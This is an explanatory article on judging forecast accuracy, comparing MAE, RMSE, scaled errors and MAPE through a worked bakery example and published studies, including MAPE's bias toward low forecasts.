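# Judging a single forecast by its error: percentage and scaled error measures

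## Forecast errors in their own units: MAE and RMSE

A forecast accuracy measure is a number that summarises how far a set of forecasts fell from the values that later occurred. Retailers use such measures to check demand forecasts, and meteorologists use them to check weather forecasts. The simplest measures are average errors in the units of the data, such as loaves, degrees or dollars. The two most common are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). Many other measures divide an average error of this kind by a quantity such as average sales or the error of a very simple forecast, so that the units cancel.

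### Testing a forecast

The measures apply to point forecasts, which give one number for each future period. The value that then occurs is called the actual, or observation. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, define the forecast error as the observation minus the forecast, so a forecast that is too high has a negative error. Some forecasters subtract the other way round, including Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen in the textbook chapter *Error measures*, who find it more intuitive for a forecast that is too high to have a positive error. The choice changes only the sign, which disappears when the forecaster takes absolute values or squares.

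A method can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, so forecasters test it on data they didn't use to build it. They split the series into an earlier training period, which they use to build the forecast, and a later holdout period, which they compare with the forecast. Smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it lets information from the holdout period into the training data.

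A forecast's horizon is how many periods ahead it is made. With daily data, a forecast of tomorrow's sales has a horizon of one, and a forecast of sales a week from today has a horizon of seven. Forecasts at longer horizons are usually worse, and they go wrong for different reasons. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that short-term movements may dominate a forecast one step ahead, while trend and season may matter most 400 steps ahead. Averaging the error over all 400 steps therefore mixes very different tasks.

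A single split is weak evidence because it gives only one forecast at each horizon, and the holdout period may fall in an unusual stretch such as the Christmas season. Svetunkov (2025) adds in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. Forecasters therefore often test from several successive starting dates, a procedure called a rolling origin. They forecast from one date, record the errors, move the date forward, give the method the observations up to the new date, and forecast again.

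A test also needs a simple benchmark, usually the naive forecast, which uses the last observation as the forecast for the next period. If the data are seasonal, the seasonal naive forecast uses the value from the same point in the previous season, so next Saturday's forecast is last Saturday's sales. The naive forecast is crude but can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise with an average of zero, no method can do better except by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues list stock prices and wind speed among the series that are close to random walks.

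### A bakery's loaves

Take a bakery that wants to know how many loaves to bake each day. On eight training days it sold 105, 95, 107, 97, 91, 103, 95 and 107 loaves, an average of 100. The baker then tests a forecasting method on the next four days, the holdout period:

| Holdout day | Actual | Forecast | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 92 | −12 | 12 | 144 |
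| 2 | 120 | 114 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 100 | 108 | −8 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 100 | 94 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Average | 100 | 102 | −2 | 8 | 70 |

The naive forecast for the first holdout day is 107 loaves, the figure from the last training day. A baker who forecasts all four days at the end of the training period uses 107 for each, while one who forecasts the next day each evening uses 107, 80, 120 and then 100.

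### Mean absolute error

The MAE is the average size of the errors, whatever their sign. With e₁ to eₙ for the n errors, the formula is

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

The bakery's MAE is (12 + 6 + 8 + 6) / 4 = 8 loaves. A baker who bakes exactly the forecast amount will be off by an average of 8 loaves a day, with bread left over on some days and too little on others. The baker can put a price on 8 loaves and decide whether the loss matters. For some decisions, the error in loaves is all the baker needs.

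The baker has to take absolute values before averaging. Averaging the signed errors gives the mean error, here −2 loaves, which measures bias, the tendency to forecast too high or too low on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean error, so an unbiased forecast can still be poor. Kolassa and colleagues show this with a series that alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has a mean error of zero and an MAE of 1. A forecast that follows the zigzag but is always half a unit too low has a clear bias and an MAE of only 0.5. Which forecast is better depends on the decisions based on it.

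A mean error is almost never exactly zero, so forecasters need a way to tell real bias from chance. They can use the tracking signal, which is the running sum of the errors divided by the MAE. By a common rule of thumb, a signal that keeps falling outside the range from −4 to 4 is evidence of bias. The bakery's errors over the four days sum to −8, which gives a signal of −1 and no reason to suspect the method.

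### Root mean squared error

For the RMSE the forecaster squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

The bakery's mean squared error (MSE), the average of its squared errors, is 70. The MSE is in squared loaves, which are hard to picture, so the RMSE takes the square root to return to loaves, giving 8.37. If the forecast has no bias, the RMSE estimates the standard deviation of the errors, the usual measure of their spread.

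Squaring gives large errors extra weight. The miss of 12 loaves on the first day makes up 38 per cent of the bakery's total absolute error and 51 per cent of its total squared error. An identity in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), an abstract on the accuracy of ocean forecasts, makes the link exact:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

The squared RMSE equals the squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors. The bakery's absolute errors of 12, 6, 8 and 6 loaves have a variance of 6, so its squared RMSE is 64 + 6 = 70. Because a variance is never negative, the RMSE can never be smaller than the MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size. Four misses of 8 loaves would give an MAE and an RMSE of 8, while three perfect days and one miss of 32 would give the same MAE but an RMSE of 16. A wide gap between the two suggests that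 a few bad days account for much of the error. The bakery's errors are fairly even, with an MAE of 8 and an RMSE of 8.37.

One odd value can change which forecast scores better. In the zigzag example, Kolassa and colleagues change a single actual from 10 to 20 and leave the forecasts alone. The constant forecast's MAE rises from 1 to 1.8 and its MSE from 1 to 9. For the forecast that follows the zigzag, the MAE rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the MSE from 0.25 to 11.25. The second forecast was better on both measures before the change, but afterwards it is better only by MAE. If the odd value was a typing error, the MSE ranking is misleading. If it came from a day when the shop ran out of bread by nine in the morning, the extra weight MSE gives to large errors may be right.

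### The median and the mean

The two measures also have different best forecasts. Suppose the baker must forecast the same number of loaves every day and considers raising that number by one. The error grows by one loaf on each day when sales are below the number and shrinks by one loaf on each day when they are above it. Raising the number therefore lowers the MAE when sales are above it on more than half of the days, so the best choice is the median, which has as many days with sales above it as below it. With squared errors, the effect of the change also depends on how far sales are from the number, and the best choice is the mean.

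In the bakery's data the median and the mean are both 100 in the training and holdout periods, so forecasting the median is the same as forecasting the mean. If a wedding order on a fifth holdout day brings that day's sales to 150 loaves, the median stays at 100 but the mean rises to 110. A constant forecast of 100 then has an MAE of 18 and an RMSE of 25.7, while a constant forecast of 110 has an MAE of 20 and an RMSE of 23.7. The baker should therefore forecast 100 to minimize MAE and 110 to minimize RMSE.

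The gap becomes serious for goods that sell rarely. Suppose sales of a special loaf average 0.6 a day and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. More than half of all days then have no sales, so the median is zero. A forecast of zero for every day therefore has the lowest expected MAE, but a baker who followed it would never bake the loaf.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, therefore argues that whoever asks for a forecast should either name the error measure in advance or say which feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean, and then use a measure that suits it. Hewamalage and colleagues describe published comparisons that break this rule, in which researchers tuned the new method on absolute errors and its rivals on squared errors, then judged all of them by MAE.

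Other forecasters think the problem is small in practice. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, argued that a forecast has too many uses for anyone to build it with the same error measure that will be used to judge it, and that there was little evidence that doing so would change how methods compare. That is plausible for data like the bakery's, where the median and mean are close, but much less so for the special loaf.

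Neither measure is better in general. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, traces the dispute over which to use back some 200 years and calls the choice a false dichotomy. RMSE is the best measure when the errors follow a normal distribution, and MAE is best when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more frequent extreme values. For other error distributions, other measures are better than both.

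### What an error in units leaves open

The baker now knows that the forecast misses by 8 loaves a day on average, but not whether 8 is a lot. That depends partly on the level of sales. Kolassa and colleagues note that an MAE of 15 is excellent for a product with average demand of about 2,000 and poor for one with average demand of 30. It also depends on how much sales vary. Missing by 8 would be bad if the bakery sold exactly 100 loaves every day, but might be good if sales swung widely. On a single series, the MAE is enough to rank two methods, but not to tell whether either is any good.

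MAE and RMSE also change with the unit. If the baker counts loaves in dozens, the same forecasts have an MAE of 0.67 and an RMSE of 0.70.

Averaging such errors over several series causes another problem. Say the bakery also sells about 2,000 rolls a day, with an MAE of 100. The average over the two products is 54. A new method halves the error on loaves to 4 and raises the error on rolls from 100 to 105. The average rises to 54.5, so the new method looks worse, even though it cut the error on loaves by 50% and raised the error on rolls by only 5%. Squaring the errors makes the imbalance much larger. An error of 100 counts 12.5 times as much as an error of 8 in an average of absolute errors, and about 156 times as much in an average of squares.

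The M-competition, one of the best-known forecasting studies, compared methods on 1,001 series, among them company, industry and population figures. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published it in 1982. In 1986 Arnold Zellner claimed that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in the competition because its RMSE was the lowest. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, report that Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little effect. Fildes and Makridakis also concluded in 1988 that good results on squared error in the competition came from a small number of series and were an effect of scale.

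The mistake was understandable at the time. Armstrong and Collopy cite a survey of 145 forecasting experts, published in 1982, in which practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other measure for comparing methods, and academics preferred it even more strongly.

Armstrong and Collopy then tested how reliable such rankings are. They took 191 annual and quarterly series from the competition, divided them into subsamples of about 20, ranked up to 13 methods on each subsample and measured the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. For RMSE the average was 0.20, and for forecasts eight quarters ahead it was −0.13. Ranking methods by how often they beat the naive forecast gave 0.70. They calculated that a researcher using RMSE would need 170 annual series to match the statistical significance that the naive comparison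 reached with 18. Scale may not be the only reason for RMSE's low correlations, since RMSE is also sensitive to outliers.

RMSE can still be used on the bakery's loaves alone. Armstrong and Collopy limit their conclusions to comparisons over many series, and say that for a single series the measure should depend on the decisions based on the forecast. Chatfield made the same distinction in a commentary printed with their reply, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992). Chatfield wrote that squared error is perfectly reasonable for one series, but that averaging it in raw form over a group of series "can be disastrous", and that readers should disregard the M-competition's results on that measure. Converting one series from dollars to pounds should not change the result of a comparison over the group.

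Researchers now often scale each series' error before averaging across series. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, divides each series' error by the average size of its past changes from one season to the next, so that a small series counts as much as a large one.

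## What judging one forecast needs that ranking does not

Suppose the baker tries a second method on the same four days and it misses by an average of 9 loaves. The first method, with an MAE of 8, ranks ahead of it. Judging the first method requires knowing whether an error of 8 loaves is good. The ranking doesn't show this, because both methods could be poor.

Some measures are useful only for ranking. The M-competition and the later M3-competition reported each method's rank and the percentage of times it beat a benchmark. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler left both out because neither shows how large the errors are. A rank also depends on how many methods take part, and a method can beat the benchmark often but by very little.

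### Dividing every error by the same number

Let MAE_A and MAE_B be the errors of two methods on one series, and let c be any positive number, such as average sales. If MAE_A < MAE_B, then

MAE_A / c < MAE_B / c

because dividing both sides of an inequality by a positive number keeps its direction. Multiplying by c reverses the step, so the scaled errors always stand in the same order as the raw ones, however many methods there are. The ratio between two methods doesn't change either, since c cancels. The first method's error is 11% smaller than the second's whether the baker counts in loaves, in dozens or as a share of sales. The same proof holds for RMSE.

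Scaling is unnecessary for ranking methods on one series, but when judging a single forecast, the divisor determines what the scaled error means. Dividing an average error of 8 loaves by average sales of 100 gives 0.08, which shows that the typical error is small relative to a day's sales. Dividing it by 10 loaves, the naive forecast's average error in the training period, gives 0.8, which shows a modest improvement over a very crude method. Dividing it by 12 gives 0.67, which is the error in dozens and no easier to judge than the error in loaves.

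The proof requires the same c for every method. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, describe what happened when they broke that condition by accident. They tested 24 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 customers of their employer, Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians. For each customer, the company's system scores the methods on past spending and averages the forecasts of the best three. They wanted to know whether this rule did better than always using the company's standard method, which takes the figure for the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum.

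Their measure was the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which divides a method's RMSE by the RMSE of the seasonal naive forecast. For the rule's blended forecast, they divided by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE instead. An MAE is never larger than the RMSE of the same errors, so the blend's scores were too high, while the single methods' scores were correct. The first analysis made the rule look substantially worse than the standard method, with a test statistic that seemed overwhelming. With the right denominator, the rule's error was 23.5% lower than the standard method's.

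The gap between the two denominators is widest for series with occasional large jumps, and many of these customers buy irregularly. Suppose the naive forecast has the errors from the earlier example, three perfect periods and one miss of 32, which give an RMSE of 16 and an MAE of 8. A method with an RMSE of 12 should score 0.75, clearly better than the naive forecast. Dividing by the MAE by mistake gives 1.5, which makes the method look worse than the naive forecast. Islam and Mohammed say that no plausibility check would have caught their mistake, because the wrong answer wasn't obviously absurd.

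### When the divisor varies

When there are several series, each usually has its own divisor, so the proof holds for each series separately but not for the average over all of them. In the earlier example of loaves and rolls, the new method had a slightly higher average error than the old one. Dividing each error by the product's average sales, 100 loaves and 2,000 rolls, reverses the order, giving an average of 6.5% for the old method and 4.6% for the new one.

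The same thing happens on real data. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, ranked 23 methods on the 3,003 series of the M3-competition by both MAE and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides each series' MAE by the naive forecast's error in the training period. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.41. One method, AutoBox2, came third by MAE and last by MASE.

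The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by its own actual, which changes the loss, meaning the penalty for each miss. Because the actual varies from day to day, MAPE can rank methods differently from MAE even on a single series. A miss of one loaf counts as 1/80 on the bakery's first holdout day and as 1/120 on the second. The baker's method misses by 12, 6, 8 and 6 loaves, which gives an MAE of 8 loaves and a MAPE of 8.5%. A method that missed by 20, 0, 5 and 5 loaves would have a lower MAE, 7.5 loaves, but a higher MAPE, 8.75%.

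### What makes a single figure readable

To judge a forecast from its error alone, the baker needs to know what a perfect forecast, a poor one, and the best achievable one would score. Only a perfect forecast has an MAE or RMSE of zero. But sales depend partly on chance, so no real method reaches zero, and a forecast's distance from zero doesn't show how much it could still improve.

Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), who work for the demand-forecasting company Blue Yonder, which sells to retailers, argue in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* that forecasters routinely ask what MAE they achieve but not "what MAE could I ideally achieve?" They say the achieved MAE can't be interpreted without the ideal one. In their view, a forecaster who knows how much of the variation is pure chance can define the ideal MAE as the error that this chance variation alone would cause.

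The poor end of the scale is harder to set than the good end. A forecast can be biased, noisy or both, and a worse one is always possible, so the reference for a poor result has to be a convention. Tichy and colleagues use the same forecast for every product, shop and day as their reference, and they set their grades so that it rates "insufficient" on most measures. The naive forecast is the more common choice.

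With both references, a forecaster can work out how much of the possible improvement a method has achieved:

share of the gap closed = (poor error − achieved error) / (poor error − best possible error)

Suppose the poor error is 10 loaves and the baker's method has an error of 8. If no method could do better than 7, the baker's method has closed two thirds of the gap and there is little left to gain. If perfect use of the available information would bring the error down to 2 loaves, the method has closed only a quarter of the gap.

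Islam and Mohammed's selection rule had an RMSSE of 0.724, which by itself shows only that it beat the seasonal naive forecast. The company's standard method scored 0.946, and choosing with hindsight the best single method for each customer and date would have scored 0.540. Islam and Mohammed calculated that their rule closed about 55% of the gap between these two scores, or 49% when measured by MASE.

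That 55% is only slightly more than the 52% closed by always using one strong method, a neural network called DeepAR. The hindsight score is not a true limit, because nobody can choose with hindsight and part of its advantage is luck. But a reference that could also average several methods, as the rule does, would have a still lower error, so the rule's share would be smaller.

### Comparing methods and comparing data

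Tichy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of comparison that forecasters often treat alike. Comparing several models on the same data is fairly safe, because whatever makes the data hard to forecast affects all the models similarly. But one model's errors on different datasets can't safely be compared, because the data may account for the whole difference.

They demonstrated this with Walmart sales from the M5 forecasting competition. They constructed artificial forecasts that were equally good in every department, then measured the total absolute error as a percentage of total sales. It was 37% in a food department and 77% in a hobby department, only because the hobby items sell in smaller numbers. The MAE was instead higher for food, at 0.90 items compared with 0.24 for hobbies. A manager would have sent the data scientists to fix the hobby forecasts if judging by the percentages, or the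 food forecasts if judging by the MAE, although neither needed fixing.

Someone who instinctively calls an error of 5% good and 20% mediocre is usually making this kind of unsafe comparison, with errors remembered from other products, companies or horizons. Tichy and colleagues give the example of a grocer with a 5% error from a time-series model and a clothing retailer with a 10% error from machine learning. Both the data and the model differ, so we can't tell from the two figures which forecasts are better.

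Even a ranking can change if "the same data" is loosely defined. At Field Nation, the standard method came second of 19 in forecasting the market total, but seventeenth when Islam and Mohammed scored the same methods at the same dates on individual customers. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%, so an error of 10% would be disappointing for the total but very good for a typical customer.

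### Two stock-market forecasts

Two published forecasts looked good until Chen and colleagues compared the forecasts' errors with the market's ordinary movement. The day-to-day change in an index is the error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's value.

The earlier of the two, Esfahanipour and Aghamiri's *Adapted Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System on indirect approach TSK fuzzy rule base* (2010), covered the Tehran stock exchange. Its abstract reports an accuracy of about 97.8%. Chen and colleagues give the model's MAPE as 1.3% and the average daily fluctuation as approximately 1.2%. Repeating the previous day's value would therefore have given a slightly smaller error than the model did, even though few people would call an error of 1.3% bad.

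The other case concerns the Taiwan stock index. Wei, Chen and Ho (2011), in *A hybrid model based on adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system*, trained a model on January to October of each year from 2000 to 2005 and tested it on November and December. Its average RMSE was 84 points, against 108 for each of two older models, and they called it superior. It had the lowest error in four of the six years. The improvement was statistically significant, at the 10% level, over only one of the two older models.

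That was a reasonable way to rank three models, but the comparison did not include a naive forecast. Chen and colleagues put the average fluctuation of the index at 83 points, about the same as the winning model's error. The two older models did much worse than a naive forecast, which requires no model.

If 83 is the average absolute change, the naive forecast's RMSE is at least 83 and probably higher, so the model may have beaten the naive forecast. Comparing an RMSE with an average absolute change is close to the mistake that Islam and Mohammed made with their denominators. A difference of one point is also too small to show that the model was worse. The case still shows that an error 22% below that of two rivals isn't necessarily evidence of skill.

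### How many forecasts a judgement needs

An error measured on a few days is itself an estimate. As *Error measures* points out, a single forecast error can't separate bad luck from a bad method, and four errors are not much better. The usual gauge of the uncertainty is the standard error of the average, which for n independent values is

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the absolute errors. The bakery's absolute errors of 12, 6, 8 and 6 differ from their average by 4, −2, 0 and −2. The squares add up to 24. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of errors because this is an estimate from a sample, gives 8, so s is 2.83 and the standard error is 2.83 / 2, or about 1.4 loaves. With so few days, a 95% confidence interval stretches about 3.2 standard errors each way, from 3.5 to 12.5 loaves. The baker can't rule out that the method's long-run error is above 10 loaves,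 the naive forecast's error in training.

Even 1.4 is probably too optimistic, because the four errors happen to be very even. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution around zero, the standard deviation of their absolute values is about 76% of the MAE. For the bakery it is only 35%. Under the normal distribution, the standard errors for an MAE of 8 loaves are:

| Independent forecasts | Standard error as a share of the MAE | In loaves |
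|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 3.0 |
| 25 | 15% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.6 |
| 400 | 3.8% | 0.3 |

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many forecasts.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, but often they are not. If the baker forecasts a week ahead every day, today's forecast and tomorrow's share six of the seven days between forecast and outcome, so a surprise on any of those six days affects both errors. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, notes that errors several steps ahead are correlated even for the best possible forecasts. Errors one step ahead are often correlated too, because the model is imperfect or the series has changed.

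Positive correlation reduces the amount of information in a holdout period. *Designing a Satellite Serviced Quantum Network Backbone for Concurrent Global Connectivity* (2026), a physics paper that faces the same problem with simulated data, gives the standard correction for large samples:

effective number = n / (1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring values, ρ₂ the correlation between values two periods apart, and so on. For an MAE the values are the absolute errors, so the correlations measure whether large misses tend to follow large misses. If ρ₁ is 0.5 and each later correlation is half the one before, the correlations add up to 1 and the effective number is a third of n, so 60 forecasts count as 20 independent ones.

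The correction can also be small. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) examines 61 weather forecasts started six days apart. The correlation between the errors of successive forecasts was 0.08 at 35 days ahead and below 0.01 at up to 15 days ahead. Putting 0.08 alone into the formula reduces the effective number of forecasts from 61 to about 53.

A block bootstrap avoids estimating each correlation. The forecaster draws runs of consecutive errors at random, joins them into an artificial holdout period, calculates its MAE and repeats this many times. The spread of these MAEs estimates the standard error, and the runs preserve the correlation between neighbouring errors. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) uses this method to put confidence intervals around the RMSE and MAPE of its forecasts.

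Errors on different series can be correlated as well. Islam and Mohammed's customer-level test pooled 66,068 errors from only 25 calendar months, and one shock to demand can affect thousands of customers. Islam and Mohammed therefore averaged the differences between methods within each month and repeated the test on the 25 averages. All 19 methods that had beaten the company's standard method were still significantly better, though smaller differences might not have remained significant.

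When two methods forecast the same days, an unusual day usually hurts both, so much of the chance variation cancels when they are ranked. In Ashley's simulations with 80 forecasts, one model's mean squared error (MSE) had to be 45% higher than the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level when the models' errors were unrelated, but only 18% higher when the errors were closely correlated. When a single error is judged against a fixed number, such as a target of 5%, the chance variation doesn't cancel in this way.

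Ashley concluded that holdout periods of much less than 40 forecasts are unlikely to be adequate. Confirming a 20% reduction in MSE typically takes more than 100 forecasts. In one of Ashley's examples, a model's 96 quarterly forecasts of US stock prices had an MSE 16% lower than that of a no-change forecast, but the difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

Another of Ashley's examples compares two models of the US wheat market over 16 quarters. One model had a 19% lower MSE, and the difference looked clearly significant. But both models had an extreme error in one quarter of 1996, and without that quarter the reduction was 15% and no longer significant at the 5% level.

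If the bakery's forecast errors are normal, it would need about 57 independent days to bring the standard error of the MAE down to 10% of the MAE. If correlation cut the effective number of days to a third, it would need about 171 days, or nearly six months.

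## Dividing each error by its own observation: MAPE and its variants

The most familiar way to make an error readable is to express it as a percentage of the actual. On the first holdout day the baker forecast 92 loaves and sold 80, an error of 12/80, or 15%. The MAPE is the average of such percentages. With y₁ to yₙ for the actuals, the formula is

MAPE = 100% × (|e₁|/y₁ + |e₂|/y₂ + … + |eₙ|/yₙ) / n

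The absolute percentage errors for the bakery's four days are 15%, 5%, 8% and 6%, so the forecast's MAPE is 8.5%. On average, it missed by 8.5% of the day's sales.

If the data are always positive, a forecast of zero for every day has a MAPE of exactly 100%, because each error equals the actual value. As Hewamalage and colleagues point out, a method with a MAPE above 100% has therefore done worse, by this measure, than forecasting zero every day.

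### How MAPE became the usual figure

Gneiting collected four surveys of business forecasters in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. In these surveys, 9% of respondents used percentage errors in 1982, 52% in 1995, 45% in 2006 and 44% in 2007. Percentage errors were more common than either absolute or squared errors in the last three surveys. Most textbooks recommended MAPE, according to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, and it was the main measure in the M-competition. In *On the validity of MAPE as a measure of population forecast accuracy*, Tayman and Swanson (1999) call it the measure that researchers use most often for population forecasts, although they argue against using it alone.

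Tichy (2023), in *Time to Retire the MAPE*, argues that the MAPE survives mainly because the managers and executives who act on forecasts find a percentage easy to understand. Forecasting researchers and most practitioners have known its flaws for many years.

For some decisions a percentage is also the right unit. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) gives the examples of investors, who often measure gains and losses in relative terms, and customers, who sometimes respond more to the relative change in a price than to the absolute one. The 2011 post *tumbling dice*, on the blog of the software company SAS, calls MAPE the most commonly used measure of forecasting performance and "for good reason, the most disparaged".

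### The need for a true zero

The percentage error of a temperature forecast depends on the temperature scale. A forecast of 22 degrees Celsius on a day that reaches 20 is 10% too high. In Fahrenheit, the same forecast is 71.6 for an actual of 68, which is 5.3% too high. In kelvin, it is 295.15 for an actual of 293.15, which is 0.7% too high.

Converting loaves to dozens divides the error and the actual by the same number, so the percentage error doesn't change. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also adds 32 to both the actual and the forecast. The 32 cancels out of the error but stays in the divisor, so the percentage changes. Percentage errors therefore make sense only for quantities with a true zero, where zero means there is none of the thing measured, such as sales, weight or population. Statisticians call these ratio-scaled data, and Armstrong and Collopy list the restriction to them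 as a disadvantage of MAPE. Kolassa, in *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, concludes that nobody should use MAPE to judge a temperature forecast.

The same problem appears when a forecaster can state one forecast as either a level or a change. Suppose a share index stands at 10,000, the forecast for tomorrow is 10,200 and the actual is 10,100. The error is about 1% of the index level. But the forecast return was 2% and the actual return was 1%, so the error is 100% of the return. A MAPE of 1% for an index level is unimpressive because the divisor includes the previous day's level, which was already known.

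Changes can also be negative, and then the percentage has no sensible interpretation. If a company forecasts a profit of $2 million and loses $1 million, dividing the error by the absolute value of the loss gives 300%, but the size of a loss is not a useful yardstick for a profit forecast.

### Actuals at or near zero

Suppose a power cut closes the bakery on a fifth holdout day, after it has sold only 2 of the 100 loaves forecast. The percentage error for that day is 98/2, or 4,900%. The MAPE over the five days jumps from 8.5% to 987%, while the MAE rises from 8 loaves to 26. If the bakery had sold nothing, the MAPE would be undefined because that day's error would be divided by zero.

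Zeros are common in real data. Hyndman and Koehler computed error measures for monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers and for monthly returns on Disney shares, and got many infinite values because both series contain zeros. Tichy says the problem has grown as retailers have begun forecasting sales of each product in each shop on each day, where the numbers are small and a day without sales is normal.

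Forecasters have several ways of handling zeros:

- They can leave out the periods with no sales. Some software does this automatically. Kolassa objects that it amounts to not caring what the forecast was on those days, although forecasts of 100 and 1,000 loaves have very different consequences when nobody comes.
- They can add a tiny number to the divisor. Yohou's *MeanAbsolutePercentageError*, a page of documentation for a forecasting library, gives a default of 0.00000001. The result is defined, but a forecast of 100 for an actual of zero then has an error of a trillion per cent.
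- They can use a separate formula for zeros. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) uses f/(1 + f), where f is the forecast. A forecast of one loaf on a day without sales then costs 50%, and a forecast of 100 costs 99%.
- They can take the arctangent of each percentage error, a proposal that Kim and Kim published in 2016. The arctangent of 15% is 0.149, so small errors barely change, but the result can never exceed 1.57, which is the score for any positive forecast when the actual is zero. Large errors lose their plain meaning, because an error of 100% becomes 0.79.

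Kolassa (2023), in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, argues that this choice strongly affects both the size of the MAPE and the forecast that minimizes it. The special loaf, which sells 0.6 a day on average and nothing on 55% of days, makes a good test. The table compares two constant forecasts, one loaf every day and no loaves ever, and gives the expected score of each under the Poisson distribution:

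| Treatment of days without sales | One loaf every day | No loaves ever |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 14% | 100% |
| Add 0.00000001 to the divisor | 5.5 billion % | 45% |
| Use f/(1 + f) | 34% | 45% |
| Take arctangents | 0.92 | 0.35 |

The forecast of one loaf scores from 14% to 5.5 billion per cent, depending on how the zeros are treated. Two of the treatments favour baking one loaf a day, which is too many on average, and the other two favour never baking it. A reader learns very little from a MAPE of 14% for such a product without knowing how the zeros were treated. If sales are large apart from a zero or two, the simplest solution is the WAPE, the total error divided by total sales, which is undefined only if the bakery sells nothing in the whole period.

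### Why forecasting low lowers the MAPE

Even without zeros in the data, MAPE has the less obvious flaw of limiting the error for under-forecasts but not for over-forecasts. Forecasts of positive quantities are never below zero, so an under-forecast can't miss by more than 100% of the actual. On the day the bakery sold 80 loaves, the lowest possible forecast, zero, would have given an error of 100%, while a forecast of 240 would have given an error of 200%.

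A forecaster can exploit this. Suppose a baker in another town sells 50, 100 or 150 loaves a day, each equally likely, and must forecast the same number every day:

| Forecast | Sells 50 | Sells 100 | Sells 150 | MAPE | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 50% | 66.7% | 38.9% | +50 loaves |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 0 |
| 150 | 200% | 50% | 0% | 83.3% | −50 loaves |

The forecast of 50 has the lowest MAPE, although the forecast of 100 is both the mean and the median of sales. A baker who followed the forecast of 50 would run out of bread on two days in three and meet only half of the demand.

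The reasoning that led from MAE to the median also explains this result. Raise the forecast by one loaf. On a day when sales y are above the forecast, the percentage error falls by 1/y. On a day when they are at or below it, the error rises by 1/y. With p(y) for the probability of selling y loaves, raising the forecast from x therefore lowers the expected MAPE as long as

sum of p(y)/y over all y above x > sum of p(y)/y over all y up to x

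The best forecast is a weighted median, in which the weight of each possible value y is its probability times 1/y. In the example, the weights 1/50, 1/100 and 1/150 are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 2. The value 50 has 6/11 of the total weight, more than half, so it is the weighted median.

Gneiting proved the general version for any distribution of positive values whose weights have a finite total. Because smaller values get larger weights, the weighted median is never above the ordinary one. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) shows that finding the model with the lowest MAPE is equivalent to minimizing absolute errors with the same weights, 1/y for each observation.

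Squaring the percentage errors still favors low forecasts. The organizers of a Kaggle competition on sales at Rossmann, a chain of drugstores, used the root mean squared percentage error. For the bakery, this error is 9.4%. Gneiting cites a result of Park and Stefanski that the best forecast under this measure is the average of 1/y divided by the average of 1/y². For the baker in the other town that is 67 loaves, still a third below the mean.

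Kolassa and Martin (2011) illustrate the effect with a die in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*. Forecasting the average roll, 3.5, every time gives an expected MAPE of 71%. Forecasting 3 lowers it to 61%, and forecasting 2 lowers it to 52%. This is the lowest expected MAPE of any forecast, even though two thirds of rolls are above 2.

Gneiting's simulation shows how strongly MAPE can favor forecasts that are too low. Simulated forecasters predicted a very volatile asset value that averaged about 1, on 100,000 successive days. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always forecast the true mean, while the "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist's MAPE was about an eighteenth of the statistician's. Values very close to zero were so frequent in these data that the weights have no finite total. No best forecast exists,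 because moving a forecast closer to zero always improves its expected MAPE.

*Error measures* warns that if a company pays forecasters according to their MAPE, a statistically shrewd one may be tempted to run the software and then cut every forecast by, say, 10%. Kolassa and Martin likewise object to choosing a method by its MAPE, because that favours methods that forecast low.

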